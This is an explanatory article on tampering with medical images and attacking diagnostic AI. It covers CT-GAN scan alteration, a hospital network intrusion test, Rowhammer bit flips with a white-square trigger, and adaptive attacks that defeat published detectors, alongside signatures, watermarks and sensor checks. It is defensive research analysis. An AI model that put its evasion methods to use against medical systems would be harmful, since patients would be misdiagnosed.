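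Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered 60 of them. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of cases where it had been added and missed it in 94% of cases where it had been removed. The researchers then told them about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, half of them altered. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 87% of the removals and 60% of the additions, although the 60% was only 9 of 15 readings.

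The paper also gives higher averages, such as 70% instead of 60%. These averages apparently include results for a lung cancer AI program, which the group says the attack fooled every time. But in the detailed results, the program still found cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose tumours the group had removed. Those results also imply that the radiologists missed 90% of the removed cancers in the first test, not 94%.

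Cruder tampering was much less convincing. When the software pasted real tumours into ten healthy scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten as fake, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake. A doctor who has an earlier scan of the same patient might notice that a tumour has vanished, unless the attacker alters that scan too.

Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could reach the scans. With a hospital's permission, they waited at night until cleaners opened the doors, then took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between the CT scanner's workstation and the hospital network. When they scanned a medical dummy, the scanner's system sent the images twice, once without encryption and once over a connection that should have encrypted them but didn't. Within ten minutes, the group had also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff.

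The hospital's software supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, confirmed that its customers did not encrypt this traffic. One hospital in 2019 is weak evidence of how many hospitals are exposed now. Encryption would have stopped the hidden computer from reading or altering the scans, but it protects an image only until the receiving system decrypts it.

False medical images have since become easier to make. Iversen (2026), in *Deepfake X-rays challenge radiologists and AI detection, study finds*, describes a study in *Radiology* in which 17 radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic, including some made with ChatGPT. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that more experienced radiologists were no better at recognising the fakes. Four AI models also classified 154 of the images. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 85%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro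 the least, at 56%, but companies have released newer models since. The Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* describes proposals for watermarks and for signatures made when the technologist takes the image.

### A hash made at capture

In 2018, Finlayson and colleagues proposed a simpler measure, in which the device stores a hash of each image at capture so that anyone who receives the image can check it later.

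How well this check works depends on where the device stores the hash. Suppose a clinic photographs a mole and the camera immediately sends the hash to the patient's insurer. If the clinic edits the photograph before submitting it a week later, its hash won't match the one the insurer holds. Sending the hash together with the image wouldn't help, because the clinic could replace both, and so could a computer like the one Mirsky and colleagues hid in their hospital test.

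### Signatures in the DICOM standard

A digital signature solves this problem because an attacker without the private key can't sign the altered image. In DICOM's *Creator RSA Digital Signature Profile* (2024), the system that creates the image, such as a scanner, hashes the image together with selected information about it, then signs the hash. DICOM calls this hash a MAC, although it doesn't use a shared secret key.

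DICOM's *Authorization RSA Digital Signature Profile* (2026) describes a second signature, for the technician or doctor who approves the image. The software identifies that person, for example from a login or smart card, and signs what they saw. If someone altered the image before approval, the signature covers the altered version. The radiologists in the CT-GAN experiment would probably have approved most of the altered scans.

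The device's signature must cover the pixels, any annotations drawn on them, details of the equipment, and the identification numbers of the image and the examination. It doesn't have to cover the patient's name or hospital number, although a manufacturer may add them. If they are left out, somebody could put another patient's name on a genuine scan and the signature would still be valid. The examination number would expose the swap only if someone compared it with the hospital's records. The doctor's signature covers any displayed information that the doctor can verify, so it may well cover the name.

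Harmless processing, such as lossy compression, cropping or noise removal, also invalidates a signature. The system that processed the image then needs to sign the new version, and the hospital has to keep the original if it wants to check the scanner's signature.

DICOM's *Basic Digital Signatures Secure Use Profile* (2022) sets out how a system, such as an archive, should handle signatures when it passes on an image. The system checks the existing signatures where possible. Before sending the image, it removes any signatures that may have been invalidated by permitted format changes, such as trimming blank characters. It then signs the parts it was able to verify. The doctor who receives the image may therefore be checking the archive's signature instead of the scanner's, so an attacker who controls the archive could alter an image and give it a valid signature.

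An attacker could also delete the signature. Signing is optional in DICOM, so a missing signature wouldn't look suspicious. To catch this, a hospital would have to set its viewing software to reject unsigned images from any scanner that normally signs them.

DICOM's *Digital Signature Profiles* (2026) still allows the old hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, alongside stronger ones, and notes that MD5's own developers advise against using it. Researchers can make two different files with the same MD5 hash, so an attacker could prepare two such images, get one signed and then substitute the other. Altering an image that a scanner has already signed is much harder, because the altered image must have the same hash as the original.

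Hospitals seem to make little use of signatures, even though software supports them. OFFIS's *SiCreatorProfile Class Reference* documents support for the device's signature in DCMTK, a software toolkit for DICOM. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues wrote that some suppliers offered signatures but they had never seen a hospital's imaging system use them. More recently, the imaging company RT Medical described signatures on its blog as "still sparsely adopted", without giving a figure.

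### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal hidden in an image's pixels. In a simple version, the scanner uses a secret key to generate a pattern of ones and zeros and writes it into the last binary digit of every pixel. This changes each pixel's value by at most one. A program with the key can check whether the pattern is still there.

Suppose an attacker replaces a cube of 4,096 points in a CT scan, 16 on each side. About half the new points will match the watermark's pattern by chance, so the program will find around 2,048 mismatches, all inside that cube. A watermark can therefore locate a change that a signature can only detect.

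Mirsky and colleagues found no medical devices that used watermarks, and suggest this may be because watermarks add noise that could interfere with diagnosis. A watermark that changes only the last digit of pixel values is probably harmless, but lossy compression would destroy it. A watermark that survives compression has to change the image more.

The watermark could then disturb a diagnostic AI model, since a universal perturbation attack also adds the same faint pattern to every image. The pathology experiments showed that a pattern's effect depends on its design as well as its strength, so even a faint watermark isn't necessarily safe. A developer would have to run the diagnostic model on the same images with and without the watermark, and repeat the test whenever the model or the watermark changes.

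### Trusting the scanner's own computer

Signatures and watermarks fail if malicious software alters the image before the scanner applies them. Technicians usually control a CT scanner from a PC that typically runs Windows. In 2018, the US Department of Homeland Security disclosed weaknesses in one Philips model, including built-in passwords, that an attacker with little skill could exploit.

Scanners can use the same protections as phones and cameras: a hardware root of trust, which holds the device's private key, and secure boot, a chain of software checks at start-up. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends such checks in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), its guidance for manufacturers. It also advises manufacturers to design devices so that breaking into one doesn't reveal the keys of others.

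Attestation would let the hospital check the scanner's software from outside. The image archive sends the scanner a random number, and the scanner's security chip signs it together with a hash of the software that the scanner loaded. The archive compares the hash with a list from the manufacturer. This detects malicious software that has replaced part of the program, but not an attacker who is exploiting a flaw in the approved software, because the hash still matches.

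Even with approved software, the workstation's signature on the finished CT image would not reveal earlier changes to the detector's measurements, such as those in Yang and colleagues' hidden trigger attack.

The FDA also recommends closing the connectors that engineers use for testing and putting tamper-evident seals on the device's case. A broken seal can show that someone has reached the wiring, but the seal would not show that someone had put a sticker on the outside of a lens.

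### When the image is intact but the model is not

The AI model that reads a medical image may be damaged even if the image passes every check. In *Hammering the Diagnosis*, Saber Latibari, Nazari and colleagues (2025) studied this risk using an attack called Rowhammer. Computer memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, in closely packed rows. A program that repeatedly accesses one row can disturb the charge in the next row and flip a bit there from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

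While a neural network runs, this memory holds its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A common format stores each weight in 32 bits, and the effect of a flip depends on which bit changes. If a weight is 0.05, flipping one of the low bits changes it by less than a millionth, but flipping the highest bit of the exponent, which sets the number's scale, turns it into about $1.7 \times 10^{37}$.

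The group trained four networks on photographs of skin lesions and flipped bits in the last layer of each. They also put a small white square in the corner of the test images as a trigger, meant to make the damaged network give an answer the attacker chose. The table labels the results "accuracy", as the paper's own table does.

| Network | Before the flips | After the flips | After the flips, with the white square |
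|---|---|---|---|
| MobileViT | 91.73% | 86.83% | 82.51% |
| ResNet18 | 91.67% | 63.55% | 65.97% |
| DeiT-S | 91.28% | 10.31% | 4.2% |
| Swin Transformer Tiny | 91.35% | 90.97% | 92.56% |

The middle column of results is the best evidence that an intact image isn't enough. Nobody had changed the photographs, so a signature on them would be valid, yet DeiT-S got about nine in ten wrong. A clinic would soon notice a failure that large, but MobileViT's loss of five percentage points would be harder to spot.

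The evidence for the trigger, a white square, is weaker. Saber Latibari and colleagues label MobileViT's 82.51% as accuracy in their table, but in the text they describe it as the share of images that got the attacker's chosen answer. If the table is right, the square did little to that network. On other data, accuracy did fall sharply when they added the square, for example from 94.24% to 13.89% on a set of chest X-rays. But they give no results for the square on an undamaged network, so it isn't clear how much of the fall required the flipped bits. Adding the square also altered the images, although the paper describes the attack as leaving them intact.

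They flipped the bits in software instead of attacking real memory. For MobileViT, they flipped 20 bits. Li, Meng and colleagues say in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* that flipping several bits at once is very difficult in practice, and that their own method needs only one flip.

Secure boot might not help against this attack, because the bits can flip after the device has started. The device could instead hash the weights again at intervals, which would be quick for MobileViT because its 5.6 million weights take up only about 22 megabytes. Storing weights as 8-bit numbers also limits the damage, because no single flip can make a weight enormous. With 8-bit weights, flips left MobileViT's accuracy at 91.35%.

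### Why hospitals find this hard to adopt

Hospitals keep scanners for many years, and Mirsky and colleagues note that scanners rarely get software updates. Many hospitals also have older scanners, databases and viewing systems that don't support encryption. One old archive can force the equipment that connects to it to work without protection. Cryptographic methods also weaken over time, so the FDA asks manufacturers to choose ones that experts expect to remain strong for the device's service life, though a patient's scans may need to be verifiable for even longer.

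According to DICOM, service or installation engineers typically set up a scanner's private key and certificate, so a dishonest engineer might be able to copy the key. Each site decides how to issue and distribute certificates.

That works within one hospital, but patients move between hospitals. If 50 hospitals each issue their own certificates and all exchange images, each has to decide whether to trust the other 49, which makes 2,450 decisions in total. Each also has to track certificates the others withdraw. A shared certificate authority would reduce this to 50 enrolments, but someone has to run it, and every manufacturer's equipment has to accept its certificates.

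Scanners pose an extra difficulty because their software reconstructs images from raw measurements. A CT scanner can produce several images from one set of measurements, such as a sharp one for bone and a smooth one for soft tissue. Each image needs its own signature, which does not show that the software calculated the image correctly. To check that, a hospital would have to keep and protect the raw measurements, then repeat the calculation.

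### What US law requires

Congress enacted the main US provision, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, in December 2022. It applies to "cyber devices", which the American Hospital Association's *FDA updates cybersecurity guidance for medical device makers* (2023) summarises as devices that can connect to the internet and may be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly, counting even a USB port, so most modern scanners probably qualify.

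The manufacturer must plan how it will find and fix security weaknesses after the device is on sale. It must also release updates, give the FDA a list of the device's software components, and have processes that provide reasonable assurance that the device is secure. These duties don't explicitly include authenticating the sensor or testing the device under physical attack. They apply when a manufacturer submits a new device, or a change that needs a submission, so an old scanner that nobody modifies isn't affected.

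The FDA's guidance explains how to meet these duties, but it is not binding. The FDA reissued it in February 2026 with few substantive changes. Al-Faruque's *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (2026) says the new version replaces references to the old rules on manufacturers' quality systems with references to the new ones. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA used a procedure meant for minor changes and technical clarifications.

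The guidance recommends that devices provide a way to verify information that originates from them, which is the closest it comes to recommending sensor authentication. One of its examples is the link between a glucose monitor and an automated insulin pump. A manufacturer could follow the recommendation as worded by protecting data as it leaves the device, without authenticating the sensor inside.

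The FDA also notes that such checks "verify data integrity, but do not verify data validity". It recommends that devices check, where appropriate, whether incoming values are within safe limits. A check like this would catch a body temperature of 60 °C, but not a false reading of 39 °C.

In practice, the FDA can insist on more than the guidance suggests. A manufacturer often gets a device onto the market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The guidance describes a hospital alarm system that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. The FDA could ask for more test data and, if the data were inadequate, would probably find that the alarm was not substantially equivalent. The FDA could presumably likewise ask the maker of a skin cancer device for tests with marked skin or a lens sticker.

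One part of the guidance fits AI poorly. The FDA considers a change to an algorithm generally unlikely to affect cybersecurity if it leaves the software's structure and connections alone, and it recommends that manufacturers submit less security documentation for such changes. Retraining an AI model could be such a change, yet it can also make the model more or less vulnerable to sticker attacks.

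It is also unclear whether a sticker that fools a diagnostic model would count as a cybersecurity vulnerability under section 524B. If it did, the manufacturer might have to release an update once researchers had published the attack.

### What EU law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, medical AI is generally high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it. A pattern on a lens or on the skin could well be such an input, but the article doesn't require a physical test or an authenticated sensor.

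Article 15 also requires these systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit their weaknesses. A clinic that marks a patient's skin to justify an operation is an authorised user of the system, so it's less clear that this requirement covers that kind of fraud.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

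The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 already applies, but its security rules are more general. Manufacturers must take information security into account when they develop software, and must specify the protection it needs against unauthorised access. They must also reduce the risks from foreseeable outside influences, including radio interference. This last duty comes closest to requiring a test under physical attack, since radio interference also misled the incubator's thermometer. But a device that tolerates the ordinary radio signals in a hospital may still fail when an attacker searches for the frequency that affects it most.

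## What can catch an attack that an authentic sensor records faithfully?

A camera's signature covers the data its sensor produced, not the scene, so a photograph of a mole taken through a patterned sticker on the lens still has a valid signature.

In the earlier invented example, a faint dark dot on the lens lowered a mole's brightness reading from 0.60 to 0.50. A darker mole with a brightness of 0.50 gives the same reading through a clean lens. If the two files are identical, no calculation on them can show which photo was taken through the dot, and a stronger signature wouldn't help. The clinic needs information from outside the file, such as a second photograph or a look at the lens. Real stickers are less uniform than this dot and may leave traces that software can detect, but this isn't guaranteed.

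Recapture, such as photographing a print of another patient's melanoma, raises the same problem and doesn't require a camera flaw like the one Adam Horshack found in Nikon's. The camera could also sign its focus distance, which would show that a supposed landscape was only 40 centimetres away. This would help little with moles, because people photograph moles and prints from about the same distance.

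The signature is still useful in an investigation because it identifies the camera. A clinic that finds one suspicious picture can inspect that camera's lens and review its other pictures.

The table shows which attacks each of five measures can catch. A "silence check" briefly switches off the sensor's own lamp or other signal to see whether the sensor still detects something. The entries follow from how the attacks and measures work, not from tests.

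| Attack | MAC or signature made at the sensor | Controlled capture | Calibration target | Second sensor | Silence check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark on the skin | No: the sensor recorded real ink | Often: staff can clean the skin | No: the target has no ink on it | Rarely: another camera records the ink too | No: ink gives off no light |
| Sticker on the lens | No: the data matches the light that arrived | Often: staff can inspect the lens | Often: the sticker alters the target's picture too | Often: the other lens has no sticker | No: a sticker gives off no light |
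| Changed lighting | No: the sensor recorded real light | Often: a dermatoscope supplies its own light | Often: the target's known colours shift | Sometimes: LiDAR doesn't rely on room light | Sometimes: an added lamp stays on |
| Interference with the sensor | No: the false voltage comes before the data | Sometimes: shielding blocks some signals | Only if the attack is active during the test | Often: the signal may affect only one sensor | Sometimes: the attacker may not stop in time |
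| Injection behind the sensor | Yes: the attacker lacks the key | Sometimes: a closed case protects the wiring | Rarely: the attacker can imitate the target | Often: the other link may be intact | Sometimes: the false data may not go quiet |
| Later edit of the file | Yes: the data no longer matches the tag | No: the edit comes after capture | No: the attacker can leave the target alone | Only if the attacker can't edit both files | No: the check is already over |
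| Recapture | No: the sensor recorded a real print or screen | Often: staff can see the patient | Rarely: a target beside the print looks normal | Sometimes: a depth sensor can detect a flat print | Only for a screen, which glows by itself |

### Controlling how the picture is taken

A clinic can prevent many of these attacks with ordinary routines. Staff can clean the skin, check the lens and hold a dermatoscope against the mole so that the device's lamp supplies nearly all the light. These steps are cheap and might also prevent some of the accidental errors that Young and colleagues found. They don't help if the clinic itself is committing the fraud, and someone using an app at home can skip them.

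Sealing the lens behind a window gives limited protection, because light still has to pass through the window and an attacker can put the sticker there. Li and colleagues' dots blurred into soft blobs because they were so close to the lens. A pattern on a window farther from the lens and nearer the skin would be sharper, so staff could see it more easily, but the attacker would also have finer control. Replacing a disposable cover would remove any sticker on it, but a dishonest supplier could tamper with the covers.

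A calibration target is a card with known colours and brightness. If a grey patch, which should look equally red, green and blue, looks too red, the light or the camera has changed. Putting the card beside the mole can reveal a coloured lamp, but may miss a sticker that affects only the middle of the picture. Staff can check for such a sticker by photographing a blank card that fills the frame.

The card's brightness affects how well this works. The faint dark dot in the example, with an opacity of 0.2 and a brightness of 0.1, changes a white card from 0.90 to

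$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

which is easy to measure. It leaves a dark card with a brightness of 0.10 unchanged. A clinic would therefore need both light and dark cards. It would also have to test the lens with a small bright light, because the scratches that He and colleagues described have little effect without one. An attacker who knows when the clinic runs these tests could put the sticker on afterwards.

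Software could also look for a sticker in a camera's ordinary pictures, because the dots stay in the same place while the skin changes. Suppose the brightness at one point usually varies by 0.15 between patients. Averaged over 900 photographs, the variation falls to about

$$\frac{0.15}{\sqrt{900}} = 0.005$$

A dot that darkens the point by 0.05 would then stand out clearly from the camera's earlier average. The signatures would show which pictures came from that camera. This method needs many pictures, so it could catch a clinic that uses one sticker on hundreds of patients, but not someone who uses a sticker once.

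### A second sensor

A second camera can reveal a sticker on the first. Comparing the colours and shapes in the two pictures would raise fewer false alarms than comparing the AI's answers, which often differ between ordinary photographs of the same mole. A clinic that investigated every disagreement between the answers would waste most of its effort.

Depth checks can detect some forms of recapture. A nose stands out from the cheeks, so a depth sensor can usually distinguish a face from a flat photograph of one. Depth checks are less useful for moles, because most moles are nearly flat and an attacker could wrap a print around an arm to copy the curve of the skin.

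Depth measurements can also be wrong. Bhupathiraju and colleagues' tests of false depth included a system that combined stereo cameras with LiDAR, so adding another sensor doesn't automatically provide a check. If a camera measures an obstacle at 20 metres and LiDAR measures it at 10, software that averages them gets 15. To detect the disagreement, the software has to compare the measurements before combining them.

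### Switching off the sensor's own signal

Active sensors, such as LiDAR, radar and the infrared drop counter in an infusion pump, send out energy and measure what comes back. A thermometer is passive because it only measures heat that is already there. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) uses this difference in a check called PyCRA.

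PyCRA switches the sensor's signal off at random moments. If $A(t)$ is the normal signal at time $t$, the sensor sends

$$B(t) = u(t)\,A(t)$$

where $u(t)$ is 1 when the signal is on and 0 when it is off. Nothing should come back while it is off, because the measured object sends out no signal of its own. If the sensor still detects one, somebody else is probably sending it.

An attacker who knows about PyCRA can watch the sensor's signal and stop when it stops, but no device can stop instantly. In one of the group's examples, the attacker's signal takes 2 milliseconds to fade. The sensor's own signal takes about 15 times as long, which could hide the attacker's. PyCRA therefore predicts how the reading should fade and calculates

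$$g = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\hat{y}_t)^2$$

where $y_t$ is a reading, $\hat{y}_t$ is the prediction and $T$ is the number of readings. Suppose the model predicts 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, but the sensor reads 1.1, 0.7 and 0.4. The differences are 0.3, 0.1 and 0, so $g$ is about 0.033. If normal noise keeps $g$ below 0.01, PyCRA raises an alarm.

The same idea can help recover the correct measurement. A car's antilock brakes use magnetic sensors to measure how fast each wheel turns. In a simulation, a false reading from one rear wheel made a car skid off an icy road. Suppose one of these sensors receives a genuine signal at 50 cycles per second and a false one at 120. When the sensor switches itself off, only the 50-cycle signal fades as predicted, so the software can discard the 120-cycle one.

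PyCRA relies on the strong assumptions that the attacker can't touch the sensor and that the measured object is genuine. Shoukry and colleagues write that, with heart monitors, the heart "cannot (we hope) be modified". Someone who inks a mole modifies the measured object, so PyCRA doesn't cover that attack.

Even within those assumptions, PyCRA can fail. Shin, Son and colleagues (2016), in *Sampling Race*, added it to a real medical drop counter and bypassed it with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple electrical parts. According to a course note on *Sampling Race*, PyCRA's only secret is when the sensor's signal changes. A digital sensor takes readings at intervals. If it takes one every millisecond and switches its signal off just after a reading, an attacker who stops transmitting within a tenth of a millisecond will be silent before the next reading, leaving the sensor with no evidence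 of an attack. More frequent readings would give the attacker less time to react, but a faster attacker could still succeed.

A camera with its own lamp could use a similar check by taking one picture with the lamp off. In a dark room, that picture should be black. An attacker's lamp would show up, and so would a phone screen displaying someone else's mole. The check would miss ink, a printed photograph or a lens sticker, because none of them gives off light.

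### Scanning the slide again

Pathology laboratories have an advantage over someone checking a photograph of skin because they usually still have the tissue. Wang and colleagues, who developed the universal pattern for pathology images, propose using the tissue to find where an attack happened. Software first looks for signs of the pattern. If it raises an alarm, staff scan the same glass slide again. If the alarm returns, they scan a reference slide that they know is clean.

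| New scan of the patient's slide | Scan of the clean reference slide | Where the fault probably lies |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | Not needed | In the network or file storage, after the original scan |
| Alarm | Alarm | In the scanner |
| Alarm | No alarm | In the patient's slide or coverslip |

A pathologist then examines the tissue without relying on the AI. The procedure covers both physical-stage and digital-stage attacks, but it is only a proposal. The group tested the detector only on images that the group had altered in software.

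The results can also mislead. If the original alarm was false, a second scan that raised no alarm would wrongly suggest that someone had altered the file. If the reference slide came from the same tampered batch as the patient's slide, both scans would raise an alarm, wrongly implicating the scanner. Laboratories should therefore keep reference slides from a different supplier. Malicious software in the scanner could also recognise the reference slide and leave its image unaltered.

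A clinic could adapt the procedure to skin by photographing the mole several times, cleaning the mole and the lens, taking several more photographs, and then photographing a calibration card. Repeating the photographs allows for ordinary variation. If the AI's answer consistently changes after staff clean the skin, a mark on the skin is a likely cause. If the card looks wrong, the problem is probably in the lens or lighting.

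### How many alarms would be real?

Wang and colleagues' smaller detector caught 99.66% of altered images and wrongly flagged 1.31% of clean ones. Because clean images would greatly outnumber altered ones, that error rate could still produce many false alarms.

Nobody knows how often such attacks happen, so assume that 1 image in 100,000 is altered. Among 10 million images, 100 would be altered and the detector would catch about 99.7 of them. It would also raise about 131,000 false alarms on the 9,999,900 clean images. The chance that an alarm is real would be

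$$\frac{99.66}{99.66 + 130{,}999} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}300}$$

A laboratory that checks 1,000 images a day would get about 13 false alarms a day but only one attack roughly every 100 days, so staff might well stop taking the alarms seriously. The group's larger detector caught 99.78% of altered images and passed 99.52% of clean ones, which would raise the share of alarms that are real from about 1 in 1,300 to about 1 in 480.

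Scanning the slide again helps if the detector's mistakes are independent. If they are, about 1 in 18 slides that trigger two alarms would really have been tampered with. But the same unusual tissue could easily cause a false alarm on both scans, so the improvement would probably be smaller.

Combining results from different parts of a slide could help more. The detector seems to check one small tile at a time. On average, it would flag one or two of 100 tiles from a clean slide, but nearly all of them if the universal pattern covered the slide. A rule that raised an alarm only when the detector flagged more than half the tiles would rarely be wrong, unless something like an odd stain affected the whole slide.

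### What doctors can catch

The pathologist's check works best against a faint pattern that misleads the AI without visibly changing the tissue, because the pathologist can still make the right diagnosis and notice that the AI disagrees. The check only works if the pathologist judges the tissue independently. It offers no protection when the AI works alone, as in a home skin app.

Doctors do less well when an attacker changes the anatomy in an image. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues used neural networks to add cancerous tissue to mammograms (breast X-rays) or remove it. The altered images reversed the AI's diagnosis in 251 of 363 cases that it had originally classified correctly. Five breast-imaging radiologists who tried to tell real images from altered ones identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images.

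Training did not reliably solve the problem. The radiologists studied 100 pairs of real and altered images, with the differences shown beside them. Afterwards, two were significantly worse at recognising real images, while the other three showed no significant change in this ability.

Checking the scanner's signature could reveal the edits that the radiologists missed, whereas a doctor examining the patient could see ink on a mole.

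### Defences that fail when the attacker plans for them

Software defences are meant to remove an attack's effect or detect the altered image. A hospital can add them without replacing its cameras and scanners, but an adaptive attacker can search for a pattern that defeats both the defence and the diagnostic model.

Wang and colleagues' blur filter worked against their standard pattern, but a pattern designed to survive the filter sharply reduced accuracy on all seven foundation models. The filter also made the images less useful to doctors. The group compares the three strengths of blur to microscopes with numerical apertures (a measure of how much fine detail a lens can capture) of 0.123, 0.049 and 0.025. With green light, such microscopes can resolve details of about 2, 6 and 11 micrometres, and many cell nuclei are smaller than 11 micrometres.

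Another defence failed against an attack that wasn't designed to defeat it. Wang and colleagues added "robustness tokens", extra learned inputs meant to make a model's features more stable. Accuracy under attack rose only from 12.3% to 14.4% for the model used to design the pattern, and fell from 48.7% to 9.96% for another model, Prov-GigaPath. The tokens barely changed accuracy on clean images, so a hospital that tested only clean images wouldn't notice the problem.

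Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, tried to defeat five published defences. One of them, called MGM, examines the numbers inside a network just before it gives an answer. It flags an image if these numbers are far from those for clean images. The attacker therefore has to cause a wrong answer while keeping the numbers close to normal. In essence, the attacker maximises

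$$L(f(x+\delta),y) - \lambda\,\|h(x+\delta)-\mu\|^2$$

The first term is the loss from the earlier attacks. In the second, $h$ is the list of internal numbers, $\mu$ is their average for clean images, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to avoiding detection. The detector uses a more complicated measure of distance, which made the calculation unstable, but attacking with this simpler measure was enough to fool it.

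Among the other defences, the ensemble averages several networks, the denoiser is meant to ignore noise, and RBF adds layers meant to limit the effect of small changes. GMM combines a detector like MGM's with training on adversarial images. The table shows accuracy on classification tasks, with the defence switched on in both attack columns.

| Defence | Images | No attack | Original attack | Attack by Levy and colleagues |
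|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM | Chest X-rays | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Ensemble | CT images of lung nodules | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Denoiser | Chest X-rays | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| RBF | Chest X-rays | 84.6% | 50% | 22.9% |
| GMM | Chest X-rays | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| GMM | Retinal OCT scans | 99% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

The results for MGM and the ensemble are the most striking because both defences had looked effective against the original attacks. Levy and colleagues attacked the denoiser without using the target network's internals. They trained their own networks with the same defence and relied on the attack transferring from those networks to the target.

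They had to replace the networks in the ensemble and RBF defences because their versions performed poorly on clean images, so those two results don't exactly test the original systems. The group says the defences provide no security. That is too strong for RBF and GMM, which still got 14% to 23% of attacked images right, though a hospital couldn't safely rely on that accuracy.

Levy and colleagues recommend protecting the hospital network and using digital signatures. They argue that hospitals can control an image at every stage, whereas someone attacking face recognition usually controls what the camera records. This is a good argument for CT scans, but a patient who photographs a mole at home also controls what the camera records.

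### A new claim to resist adaptive attacks

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, October 2026) describes a detector that adds weak random noise to an image and checks how much the network's answer changes. The noise should disrupt a delicate adversarial perturbation more than it disrupts the picture. The detector repeats the test eight times and uses the median, so that one unusual noise pattern doesn't decide the result.

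The tests covered three networks and four standard attacks, using chest X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs. On average, the detector caught 94.8% of attacked images and raised false alarms on 3.0% of clean ones. At the assumed rate of 1 attack in 100,000 images, only about 1 alarm in 3,200 would be real.

They also claim that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against the method, because it is difficult to make a perturbation that resists noise, but they didn't try to make one. Athalye and colleagues' 2017 attacks already survived random noise along with changes of angle and brightness, so the claim is hard to accept. A noise-resistant perturbation may have to be stronger and easier to see, but that needs to be measured.

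The test also made detection easier by stopping each attack as soon as the network changed its answer. In an invented example, a network gives a diseased X-ray a 95% probability of disease, and the attack stops at 45%, just below the 50% threshold. Adding noise moves the probability back to 80%, and this large change raises an alarm. An attacker who continued to 2%, while averaging over random noise, might produce an image that noise moved only to 5%, a change small enough to look normal.

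Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska left failed attacks out of their main results. With these included, the detector caught 86.1% of the attacked images for one network on chest X-rays. Missing a failed attack usually does little harm, so leaving them out is a less serious weakness than the lack of an adaptive test.

| Defence | Did the attacker plan for it? | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, tested by Wang and colleagues | Yes | Accuracy fell sharply again |
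| Small detector by Wang and colleagues | No | Caught 99.66% of altered images |
| Five defences tested by Levy and colleagues | Yes | Accuracy fell to between 0% and 22.9% |
| Noise test by Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska | No | Caught 94.8% of attacked images |

In all these tests, the attacks were changes to image files. A sticker that fools a model through a camera works despite the sensor's noise, so the noise test might be less effective against it. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska acknowledge that their method is weaker against patches, but argue that people would easily see a patch on an X-ray. That argument is less convincing for a faint lens sticker, or for a pen mark on skin, where marks are common.

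### Detecting an attack from the chip's emissions

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes. In the preprint *SentinelAI*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues propose using these signals to detect adversarial inputs. Their system first records the chip's normal signals for each answer the network can give. If the network then labels a picture as a cat but the chip's power use doesn't resemble its usual power use for cat pictures, the system flags the picture as suspicious.

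They report that combining the emissions with measurements from inside the network caught 97.4% of attacks, with false alarms on 1.6% of normal inputs. The internal measurements alone caught 84.6%, and the emissions and timing alone caught 78.1%, with false alarms on 4.1% of normal inputs. The emissions are therefore the weaker part of the system, although they may add useful information.

There are good reasons to doubt these figures. The network takes 12.4 milliseconds to process an image on one of the test phones, and the system measures power 1,000 times a second, so it gets about 12 power readings per image. That is very few for distinguishing small differences among millions of calculations. The system takes about 124 electromagnetic readings in the same time. An ordinary image network also performs the same sequence of operations on every picture, with only the numbers changing, so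 power use may barely differ from one picture to the next.

Sato and colleagues say that detection fell only to 93.5% when attackers adapted to the whole system over ten rounds. The preprint doesn't explain how the attackers predicted or controlled the chip's emissions. If they couldn't do that well, the test was easier to pass than it sounds. The preprint also has a placeholder where its funding sources should be, so it may be unfinished.

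The experiments used everyday objects, traffic signs and faces, not medical images. To show that the method could help a clinic, researchers would need to photograph the same moles with and without ink or a lens sticker, using several identical devices. They would also need to test it under ordinary changes in temperature, battery level and lighting, because a detector that reacts to a warm phone would raise many false alarms.
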